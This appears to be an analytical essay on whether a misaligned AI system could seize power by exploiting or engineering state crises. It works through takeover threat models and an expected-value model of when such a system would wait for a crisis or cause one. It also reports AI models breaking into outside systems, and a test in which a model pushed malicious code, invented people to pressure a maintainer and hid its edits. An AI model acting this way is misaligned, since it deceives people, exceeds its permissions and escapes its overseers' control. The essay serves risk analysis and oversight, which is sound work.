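
The table compares a human vanguard with a hypothetical AI system much more capable than those of 2026.

| | Human vanguard | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Members who can fight, and soldiers who may join them | None, unless it recruits people or takes over weapons |
| Programme | Promises that many people want, such as peace and land in 1917 | Could draft one, but few people would knowingly choose an AI ruler |
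| Local knowledge | Members know which regiments and officials are wavering | Knows what people have written down or recorded, and little else |
| Key buildings | Can occupy them | Could run or disable some from a distance, but can't stop anyone from walking in |
| Speed and numbers | Thousands of people who need sleep and meetings | Possibly millions of copies, working day and night |
| Survival | Can hide and live off the land | Needs data centres that other people own |

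The AI system's clearest advantage is the number of copies that could run at once. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever has trained a model can run many copies. In a 2022 post in the newsletter Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagined a system that could do any job a person can do from a computer. He estimated that the computing power needed to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

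Such counts are very rough. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* divides GPT-5's daily output of 19 trillion tokens (pieces of text) by the roughly 240,000 that a person processes in a day, which gives about 80 million "digital workers". But Epoch AI points out that a model's tokens may be worth less than a person's. If the model needed ten times as many tokens for the same job, the count would fall to about 8 million.

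These copies could not physically guard a telephone exchange, but Karnofsky expects them to find human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies could rent servers and buy property, giving the AI system a headquarters that the authorities might not recognise. Karnofsky admits that the details are speculative.

The evidence about access to networks is better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The tests described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error left the models online. The cases are therefore stronger evidence of what the models can do than of what they would seek. They also show that an intrusion can go unnoticed for months. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only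 in August because its first search missed it.

In peacetime, companies that do notice a problem have time to react. After an OpenAI agent hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, in July, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). A company in a country at war might feel unable to slow down.

Lacking a political programme may hinder an AI system more than lacking weapons. Soldiers in Petrograd stood aside partly because the Bolsheviks promised to end the war. An AI system would probably have to work through a human movement with its own goals, and the members might turn against the system if they discovered they were serving it.

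### The conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, has made the best-known historical case that a small force can overcome these handicaps. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three campaigns from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro led Spanish expeditions against the Aztec and Inca empires, and Afonso de Albuquerque commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean.

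| | Cortés, 1519–21 | Pizarro, from 1532 | Afonso, 1506–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 men at first, about 1,000 at the final siege | 168 soldiers at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponent | An empire of several million people | A larger empire | Several rich states, some with more cannon than the Portuguese |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final siege | Some of the Inca generals | Local allies, who were crucial |
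| Crisis | Smallpox, which arrived during the campaign | Epidemic and civil war before the Spanish arrived | None, in Kokotajlo's account |
| Result | Took the capital and the empire | Took the empire, with full control only in 1572 | Took important ports |

Kokotajlo thinks these men won despite having a tiny share of the world's resources, knowing little about their opponents and quarrelling among themselves. Their weapons were better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly so. He guesses that the rest of their advantage came from strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. By analogy, an AI system might be able to take over without miraculous inventions if it had better software for drones, hacking and propaganda, and an advantage in cunning about as large as Cortés's.

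Readers objected that disease was a large part of why the conquests succeeded, so Kokotajlo added a caveat that small forces could make such conquests "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". With that caveat, the conquests would support the first premise, that small groups succeed mainly against states that are already weak. Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests.

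Some of the reasons appear in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, where Kokotajlo wrote down predictions and then checked them against a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history. Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and ruled through him for months before the disease arrived. The revolt that drove the Spanish out of the capital came after Cortés's men committed a massacre while he was away. Smallpox also killed many of his allies, including some of their leaders.

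The order of events is a good argument, but much of the evidence for those months comes from Cortés's letters to the Spanish king, and he had good reason to exaggerate his control.

The argument is weaker for Peru. Kokotajlo thought disease mattered there because it reduced the number of Inca troops and set off a civil war. He thought Pizarro would have done just as well without the disease if the Inca had had the same war and a smaller population. Even on this view, the Inca elite was sharply divided, since the ruling family had been fighting over the throne when Pizarro arrived.

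### Native allies and failed expeditions

Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army at the final siege of the Aztec capital. One of Kokotajlo's readers argued that Cortés and Pizarro relied on local allies to destroy new and very unpopular empires, and that the Spanish did much worse against the Maya, who were already divided into many small states. On this view, the fall of the Aztecs was largely a war among the peoples of Mexico, and the Spanish gained most from it.

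Kokotajlo could answer that winning allies is the skill that makes a small force dangerous. But historians disagree about whether Cortés was unusually skilful. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, attributes the Aztec defeat to European disease and the psychological effect of Spanish weapons, and criticises older accounts for contrasting Aztec irrationality with Cortés's supposed cunning. If Gardiner is right, the conquest is weak evidence of what a modest advantage in strategy can achieve.

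Kokotajlo also denies picking only the successes, arguing that the conquistadors had few failures. Some of their failures were serious, though. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated him. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four are known to have survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Afonso failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513.

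Of the three campaigns, only Pizarro's in Peru began during a crisis. Mexico was not in crisis when Cortés landed, but the Aztecs had a permanent weakness because they ruled over armed cities that resented paying them tribute. Afonso faced states with neither problem, but he took only their ports, which he could supply by sea. Neither the United States nor China contains armed cities waiting for a chance to revolt, so an AI system would probably need a crisis to create divisions as useful as those Cortés found.

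Keeping these conquests also depended on ships that kept bringing men, horses and weapons from places neither empire could attack, and on repeated epidemics that reduced the native population for generations. The conquistadors could also eat local food. An AI system would not have this outside support, and its supplies would come from the society that was breaking down around it.

### Why an AI system would need people

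AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. People provide all three, and they might stop if the state were collapsing. A data centre's back-up generators usually hold fuel for a day or a few days, and its spare parts might last for months. The chips could work for years, but replacing them takes suppliers in many countries. An AI system could survive a short blackout but would probably fail if the state collapsed completely.

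This *dependence objection* would no longer apply to *self-sufficient AI*. Ajeya Cotra proposed this as a forecasting milestone in January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The term means AI systems that, together with their robots, factories and power supply, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips and build power stations to run the chips. Cotra thinks such AI systems might exist within five years and are more likely than not to exist within ten.

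Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defended this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee for the magazine Asterisk. Lee gave a less than 10% chance that it would happen within twenty years and a 10–20% chance that it would never happen. His median estimate was fifty years.

Lee's main reason is that physical machines have repeatedly spread more slowly than people expected. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots bring lunch to students and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The robots worked well, but they still weren't common by the time of the debate. Robots also lack the sensitive touch of a human hand, and a prototype may need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades.

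Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he suggests, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because the workers knew thousands of things about particular machines that nobody had written down.

Cotra thinks the main problem with today's robots is their software, which is improving quickly. Chip production can't keep up with demand, so companies have a strong reason to train AI on the tasks that limit production, including those with no written instructions. A general enough system could also read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and learn by trial and error. AI systems far more intelligent than people might instead invent something better than robots, such as tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough system would probably find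 a way, but thinks it could take decades.

The number of robots is still very small. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but they consider that pace unreliable because it started from such a small number. The world's current supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 a year.

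The number of robots working at any time depends on how long they last as well as how many are made. Factories making 500,000 robots a year could sustain at most about 500,000 if each lasted one year, or 5 million if each lasted ten. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, so even 5 million robots might not be enough to replace them.

Production could grow much faster if robots became really useful. Denain and Rivière think if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. But that assumes suppliers and transport keep working and governments can keep order. A collapse would disrupt all of these, so an AI system would have to become self-sufficient before the state broke down.

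In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how AI's dependence on people could end in stages. At "adequacy", machines could barely keep an industry going without people. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Cotra expects that once the industries that produce AI reach supremacy, every country will rely on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could then easily take over the world if they wanted to.

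An AI system powerful enough to defeat a strong state would not need a crisis. The argument about crises therefore matters most in the years before such a system exists, when an AI system might be able to exploit a weak state but not defeat a strong one. During most of those years, it would also still need people.

### Ruling through the people who keep the machines running

An AI system would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, but one that aimed only for control could let people live and have them do the work. Cotra accepts in the January post that AI systems might keep firm control of the world while relying on people for important physical tasks.

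Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which two groups of people fight a war and the one with AI advisers wins. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers, and they use the humans who obey them to put down those who don't. Cortés and Pizarro both began similarly, by giving orders through a captive emperor.

Cotra and Lee discuss a more direct arrangement, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them exactly what to do. The workers would need little training, because the system would supply the knowledge. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he doubts that anyone would put up with it.

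Cotra and Lee disagree about how many workers the system would need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee expects tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone lines are spread across the world and each needs someone nearby. If one worker in a thousand were willing to risk sabotage, the system would face 20,000 saboteurs in a workforce of 20 million, but only five in a workforce of 5,000. A small workforce would also be much easier to bribe or threaten.

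People often keep working under rulers they hate. After Germany occupied Denmark in 1940, the Danish government and police stayed in place and most people went on with their jobs. In August 1943 a wave of strikes and sabotage ended that arrangement, and the government resigned. Germany then used its troops in the country to impose martial law. An AI system would need armed people or machines to do the same.

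Ruling through local leaders has risks too. Pizarro's puppet emperor, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But he failed to retake the capital, and his followers gradually became discouraged.

A crisis could make people more willing to obey. When wages have stopped and the electricity is off, whoever restores them gains a great deal of influence, and most people would not ask whether an AI system had planned the recovery. The system might not need to reveal itself, because ministers could sign the orders it drafted and believe that they were still governing. This control would be hard to detect but fragile, because a minister who became suspicious could stop signing.

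### Whether the crisis would strike a decisive state

An AI system could rule a small country in this way and still control very little of the world's computing power. It would gain some territory and perhaps a safe place for its servers, but its opponents could keep building better AI elsewhere.

An AI system that captured a decisive state might still not secure everything it needed. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2026), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, list five inputs that the industry gets from few sources: chips, energy, skilled people, capital and training data. None can substitute for another, so a shortage of one can stop production. If each had an independent 80% chance of staying available during a crisis, the chance of all five staying available would be about 33%.

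An AI system in power would not need all five immediately. It could run on chips already installed, and it might have little use for investors. But a system that controlled only the United States would depend on foreign companies for most new advanced chips. Its supply of computing power would shrink every year as chips failed, unless it could trade with other countries or build its own factories.

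A great power's collapse would damage the world economy, which could weaken other states, but several great powers remained even after the First World War.

### What rival states and rival AI systems might do

Foreign states often intervene when a neighbour falls to revolutionaries, with mixed results. The Romanian army ended Kun's government. Britain, France, the United States, Japan and others began sending troops to Russia in 1918, but their people were tired of war, most of the forces were small, and the Bolsheviks survived.

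Governments would have more reason to act against an AI system that had taken over a state, because it might threaten all of them. They could bomb its data centres, cut its cables or refuse to sell it chips. But if the captured state had nuclear weapons, and the officers in charge of them still obeyed orders, an attack would be extremely dangerous. The threat of nuclear retaliation would protect the AI system as it protects human governments. Foreign leaders might also fail to realise that an AI system was in charge, or decide that they would benefit from a rival's troubles.

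Other AI systems might also stop an AI system from gaining lasting control. Many companies and governments will have powerful systems, and those that remain under human control could help to find and defeat one that does not. Karnofsky doubts that this balance of power would protect people. He argues that if AI systems in general had different goals from ours and were willing to cooperate with each other, the outcome would depend on their total strength compared with that of humans.

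Such cooperation would be difficult to arrange. Systems from different developers could have very different goals, and the others might report a system that proposed a plot. Each would also have to trust its partners to share power after winning. Copies of a single model might cooperate more easily, since they would have more reason to expect similar behaviour from one another.

The Spanish conquests suggest that divisions among AI systems may not protect humanity. Cortés had to fight the force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of the conquest, yet neither the Aztecs nor the Incas exploited these conflicts well enough to survive. Kokotajlo expects that AI systems could likewise defeat humanity while competing fiercely among themselves. Unlike the Incas, people today can study an opposing AI system's design and build rivals to it.

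### How emergency powers could help or stop an AI system

Governments take on extra powers in a crisis, and they could use some of these to disable an AI system quickly. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off almost all of the country's internet access for five days during mass protests. A 2025 law in Texas requires large new users of electricity, such as data centres, to be able to disconnect when the grid is short of power. A government that had to choose between supplying power to hospitals and to data centres would probably choose the hospitals.

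Shutting down AI becomes harder as more of the country depends on it. If the same data centres scheduled food deliveries and ran the payment system, switching them off could make the crisis worse, and officials might hesitate until it was too late.

An emergency could instead give AI systems more authority if a government short of staff handed them urgent work. Emergency measures can outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, kept it for two years, and then wrote some of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

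War could also supply the machines that an AI system lacks. In the Second World War, the US government converted car factories to military production. American fighter plane output had been growing by about 25% a year, and Denain and Rivière calculate that it then grew 2.8-fold each year. A government that mobilised its industry to build robots could bring self-sufficient AI closer by several years. Such a state would be working well under pressure, so the greatest danger might come from a strong government in an emergency rather than a collapsed one.

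How a government treats AI systems during a crisis probably depends on whether it blames AI for the crisis. Officials would want to disconnect a system they suspected of causing a blackout, but they would welcome an AI system's help against an epidemic or an invading army. A misaligned system would therefore have a good reason to be as useful as possible during a crisis it had not caused.

### METR's judgement of current models

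AI systems in 2026 are probably not capable of most of this. Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

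Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued more broadly that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

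The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Evaluators may therefore struggle to tell when a model has become capable enough to exploit a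 crisis.

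## Whether an AI system could cause the weakness itself

Wars, economic slumps and epidemics seldom disable a powerful state, so an AI system that needed a crisis might wait decades for one. According to premise 4, it would not have to wait, because it could itself weaken the state. *Inducement* covers only deliberate attempts, so a blackout caused by a software bug would not count.

An attempt to weaken a state has to do enough damage and stay hidden until it has done so. Governments and plotters have tried this many times, and their record gives some idea of how hard it is. Most of them had far more resources than an AI system would.

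### Scenarios in which an AI system starts a crisis

Wasil and colleagues imagine a company that lets an AI system automate much of its research. Within days or months the system surpasses the best human scientists. It sets up a smaller system outside the company's supervision, and the smaller system starts a pandemic and disguises it as natural or as terrorism. The plan is an example of inducement because the pandemic, besides killing many people, disrupts the infrastructure that the government would need to find the AI system and respond.

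They call this story "quite unlikely" on its own. They say a system that capable could probably make better plans, "perhaps first by instigating a great power conflict". A footnote mentions a system that works with terrorists or hostile states to make such a conflict more likely. They don't explain how either plan would work, because the scenarios are meant to help officials prepare and are not forecasts.

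An AI system that could start a war might be strong enough to take over without a crisis, while a weaker one would find it harder to start a war. The scenario therefore requires a system that can cause a crisis but still needs one to take power, and nobody knows how wide that range of ability is.

One part of the scenario requires much less ability from the AI system. Before anything goes visibly wrong, the system helps its allies inside the company argue that they should have more power and that people calling for stronger safety measures should not be trusted. This is elite fracture within one company, and the system causes it just by talking to people who already rely on its advice.

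AI systems might instead exploit weakness that already exists. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, notes that states with weak political institutions are especially prone to civil war, and suggests that AI systems might win such a war and form their own state. That state would probably hold little of the world's computing power, however. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses Chile's 1973 military coup as a precedent and thinks a misaligned AI system could conceivably organise something similar remotely. The Chilean army was intact and obeyed its commanders, so a similar coup would not require the state to have broken down.

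### Germany's attempts to start revolutions

During the First World War, Germany tried to weaken several of its enemies from within. Its ally, the Ottoman sultan, declared a holy war in November 1914, and German planners hoped that Muslims would rise against British, French and Russian rule. Most Muslim soldiers in the British and French armies kept fighting. In 1916 Germany sent about 20,000 rifles to Irish rebels, but the British navy intercepted the shipment, and the Easter Rising in Dublin failed within a week.

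Germany made its first serious attempt to start a revolution in Russia through Alexander Helphand, a socialist known as Parvus, who proposed in 1915 to bring down the tsar with a wave of strikes. The German government gave him a million roubles, and he expected the revolution in January 1916. Some strikes took place that month, but the monarchy survived. It fell thirteen months later, and Helphand had little to do with its fall.

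Germany then let Lenin and about thirty companions cross its territory by train. This may have been its most valuable help. Lenin turned his party against the Provisional Government in April and pushed it to seize power in October. Trotsky wrote in 1935 that there would have been no October Revolution if neither he nor Lenin had been in Petrograd. But Lenin might have found another way home, and other exiles made the same journey a few weeks later.

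Historians disagree more about the German money. The German foreign minister, Richard von Kühlmann, wrote in December 1917 that a steady flow of German funds had allowed the Bolsheviks to build up their newspaper and widen their support, but he had reason to claim credit. In 1995 the historian Semion Lyandres examined the intercepted telegrams that the Provisional Government had used as evidence against Lenin. He concluded that they concerned ordinary trade and did not show German money reaching the party.

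Whatever Germany spent in 1917, it had also paid for revolution in Russia in 1916 and got only a few strikes. In 1917, the tsar had already fallen and soldiers were forming committees. German help probably made a Bolshevik seizure of power more likely, but it exploited a weakness that the war and Russia's own rulers had created.

Germany also paid for its success. The new Soviet embassy in Berlin supported German revolutionaries during 1918, and the German monarchy fell that November.

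### Small plots that started large wars

The strongest historical support for premise 4 comes from Sarajevo. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, one of a handful of young conspirators, shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war, and within five years the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies had fallen. The conspirators could not have defeated a single regiment, so the case shows that a group far too weak to overthrow a state can still set off events that destroy one.

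The 1914 assassination in Sarajevo led to a general war because Austria-Hungary's leaders already wanted to crush Serbia and alliances drew in the other powers. Two Balkan wars in 1912 and 1913 had ended without a general war. Chin similarly observes that minor triggers can escalate quickly in an unstable world, which makes the trigger hard to predict. A plotter would also have trouble predicting which event would escalate.

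The plotters did not end up in power. Princip died in prison in 1918. Colonel Dragutin Dimitrijević, the Serbian intelligence chief who had helped arm the conspirators, was shot by a Serbian firing squad in 1917. In Russia, the Bolsheviks gained the most from the war, but they had not planned it.

In September 1931, Japanese officers in Manchuria set off an explosion on a railway, blamed Chinese soldiers and used it as a pretext to occupy the region, although their government in Tokyo had not ordered this. They kept the region because they already commanded an army there. An AI system might be able to create such a pretext, but it would also need something like that army.

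### How often covert regime change succeeded

We can't judge how often such attempts work from a few famous plots. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched declassified records for every American attempt to replace a foreign government during the Cold War. In a 2016 summary, she counted 66 covert attempts, 26 of which (39%) brought a US-backed government to power. She revised the number of attempts to 64 in her 2018 book, *Covert Regime Change*. The table uses the 2016 figures.

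| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a party win an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Sponsoring a coup | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Supporting armed groups | 36 | 5 | 14% |

Helping a party win an election and backing a coup both require a working state, because officials must count the votes or obey the new commander. Supporting armed groups is the method closest to a vanguard seizure, and it usually failed. Even the 75% success rate for elections is hard to interpret, since some of the favoured parties would have won without help.

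The failures included attempts to support resistance fighters inside the Soviet Union, the only superpower among the targets. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, American and British intelligence sent agents to Ukraine and the Baltic region. Soviet security services caught most of them and used some as double agents.

A superpower also backed these operations and could offer money, weapons, embassies and the promise of diplomatic recognition afterwards. An AI system would have none of these unless it stole them or worked through people who had them. It might have other advantages, such as being able to run many operations at once and keep trying for years without a change of president. The success rates are therefore a rough guide at best, and they probably overstate an AI system's chances against a decisive state.

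### Whether AI persuasion could divide a country

An AI system might try to divide a country through what people read. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American accounts on social media, tried this during the 2016 US election. Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users several times in 2016 and linked their answers to the posts that appeared in their feeds.

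In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw the most. The study found no meaningful link between this exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

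That finding covers only posts on one platform, not the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, which newspapers reported on for weeks, or the years of argument about the election afterward. A campaign that changes no votes can still make people distrust the election result once they learn about the campaign.

Chatbots persuade people better than posts do. In a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. A model tuned for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at first. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked much better than tailoring it to the person. The most persuasive models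 also made more false claims.

In a follow-up a month later, roughly 40% of the effect remained, so a shift of 16 points would shrink to about 6. The participants were paid to have the conversation, heard from only one side and had nothing at stake in the answer. Changing someone's opinion on a policy is also much less than getting them to desert, since a soldier who thinks the government is wrong about housing can still guard the ministry.

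Measuring mass opinion may miss the risk, because an AI system might need to mislead only a few people. The split between Kerensky and Kornilov in 1917 began when one go-between misrepresented each man to the other. An AI assistant that summarised messages between officials who already distrusted one another would be in a similar position. No published experiment has tested whether an assistant could mislead people who run a state in this way. They could check its summaries through advisers, intelligence services and telephones, but direct communication may not prevent a misunderstanding. Kerensky and Kornilov had a telegraph line and still misunderstood each other.

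### Language models in war games

Several studies have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models each run a simulation with eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five showed some tendency to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few runs they used nuclear weapons.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models the same US–China crisis that 214 national security experts had played. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed on particular actions, and the results depended on which model was used and how it was instructed. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered.

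These results are a good reason not to let a language model decide whether to go to war. They are weak evidence for inducement, because the models played national leaders and didn't have to persuade a real government. To start a war between the United States and China, an AI system would have to change what human leaders decided. Aggressive advice from a model would be only one of many inputs to that decision, and the RAND researchers who examined this route thought it unlikely to cause a major war by itself.

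The models may also have treated the exercise as a game, in which using a nuclear weapon has no real consequences. Human players sometimes do the same. Nobody knows how the models would behave if they were given evidence that the missiles were real.

### The test in which a model pressured a real person

In July 2026 an AI system tried to manipulate a stranger in the real world. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the 122 runs, it found a total of 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

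In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

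Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish its task, and in some runs a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible to finish by legitimate means. AISI (2026) later confirmed that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examining whether the model had simply taken the maintainer for part of the test. They replayed the episode in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked directly, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone real, but it attacked in every one of those runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

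Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 new simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
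| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The low figures for newer Anthropic models may reflect better training. But those models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure may be too high, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges.

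Two findings matter for premise 4. First, when Mythos 5 held back, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, whereas several other models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of bounds. A model held back mainly by practical obstacles would attack more often as it became more capable. Second, detection was fairly quick. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on alert people.

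This is still very far from weakening a state. The model was trying to complete a puzzle, and it failed to fool one volunteer. To split a government, an AI system would have to fool many suspicious people for months and have a goal that made the effort worthwhile.

### Waiting for a crisis or causing one

A simple model helps to show when a power-seeking system would prefer to cause a crisis. Suppose that usable windows of state weakness arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and that developers replace or correct the system at an average rate of δ a year. Whichever comes first decides the outcome. The chance that a window comes in time is:

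λ / (λ + δ)

Now suppose the system tries to cause a window. The chance that someone catches it first is d, and the chance that the attempt works if nobody does is q. The attempt then produces a window with probability:

q(1 − d)

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose λ is 0.02, or one usable window every 50 years on average, and δ is 0.5, or one replacement every two years. The chance that waiting works is then 0.02 / 0.52, or 3.8%. If q is 0.1 and d is 0.7, causing a window works 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time, so the two options are about equally unlikely to work.

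| Average time before replacement | Waiting | Causing |
|---|---|---|
| Six months (δ = 2) | 1% | 3% |
| Two years (δ = 0.5) | 3.8% | 3% |
| Twenty years (δ = 0.05) | 29% | 3% |

Fast replacement makes waiting for a crisis much less attractive but does not change the chance of causing one. With these values of λ, q and d, causing a crisis becomes the better option if developers replace the system more often than about every 19 months. AI companies often release new models faster than that, but the choice depends on how soon the system's goals disappear. If each model passed its goals to the next, δ would be low even with a new release every few months, and waiting would be the better option.

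A system could also combine the two by waiting until it learned that it was due to be replaced and then trying to cause a crisis. With δ at 0.5, that raises the chance of a window to 6.7% (3.8% plus 3% of the remaining 96.2%). Developers would therefore have good reason to watch a system most closely just before they retire it.

The comparison so far leaves out the option of doing neither. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a successful takeover is worth 100 to the system, a failed one 0 and continued cooperation 60, and that a window gives it a 70% chance of success. Suppose also that if the system tries to cause a crisis and fails, but nobody notices, it can go back to cooperating. The first column below gives the expected value of each option for this system, and the second gives it for a system that gets almost nothing from cooperating and expects to be replaced within months.

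| Option | Cooperation worth 60, δ = 0.5 | Cooperation worth 1, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never try | 60 | 1 |
| Wait for a window | 60.4 | 1.7 |
| Try to cause one | 18.3 | 2.4 |

In the first case, trying to cause a crisis would be a very bad gamble, because the system would probably lose the 60 points it already had. Waiting is barely better than never trying. In the second case, the system has almost nothing to lose, and causing a crisis is its best option. The danger depends heavily on what a system expects to happen to it if it behaves well. Goldstein applies the bargaining account of war to AI and expects people and AI systems to have trouble making promises the other side could trust.

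The table gives a takeover the same chance of success in either kind of window, which may be wrong. A system that caused a crisis could choose the time and the country, and could prepare for what came next. A crisis that arrived by chance would probably strike somewhere less useful to it. But great wars and depressions involve forces far larger than any plotter controls, so an engineered crisis might be shallower and shorter. Investigators would also look for whoever caused it. In the second column, causing a crisis stops being the best option if the chance of success in an engineered window falls below about 47%.

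The formulas treat q and d as separate, but they are linked, because a larger operation would do more damage and leave more traces. Defenders can also raise d. Wasil and colleagues recommend resident inspectors, regular government interviews with employees of AI companies, and a hotline whose staff know how to recognise an AI emergency. These measures would help against both strategies, because officials who discovered a hidden goal while the system was waiting could correct it.

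### Whether states act when they have a temporary advantage

A model of this kind assumes that whoever gets an opportunity will use it. In the early 1980s, many American strategists made the same assumption about the Soviet Union, which they feared would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. In response, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (1984) found in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* that states have seldom gone to war just because they had a temporary military advantage.

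States do not always attack when they have an advantage over a rival. In 1905 Russia, France's ally, had lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany had a better chance against France than it would have for years, but it did not attack. It went to war in 1914, when Russia had largely recovered. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

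Stephen Van Evera, however, argues that windows do make war more likely, especially when leaders see their own position getting worse. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 knowing that its enemy was much stronger, partly because an embargo was draining its oil reserves. An AI system that expects to be replaced is in a similar position. Goldstein points out that AI systems as a group would keep gaining power, which would normally favour waiting, but an individual system may have only months before it is replaced.

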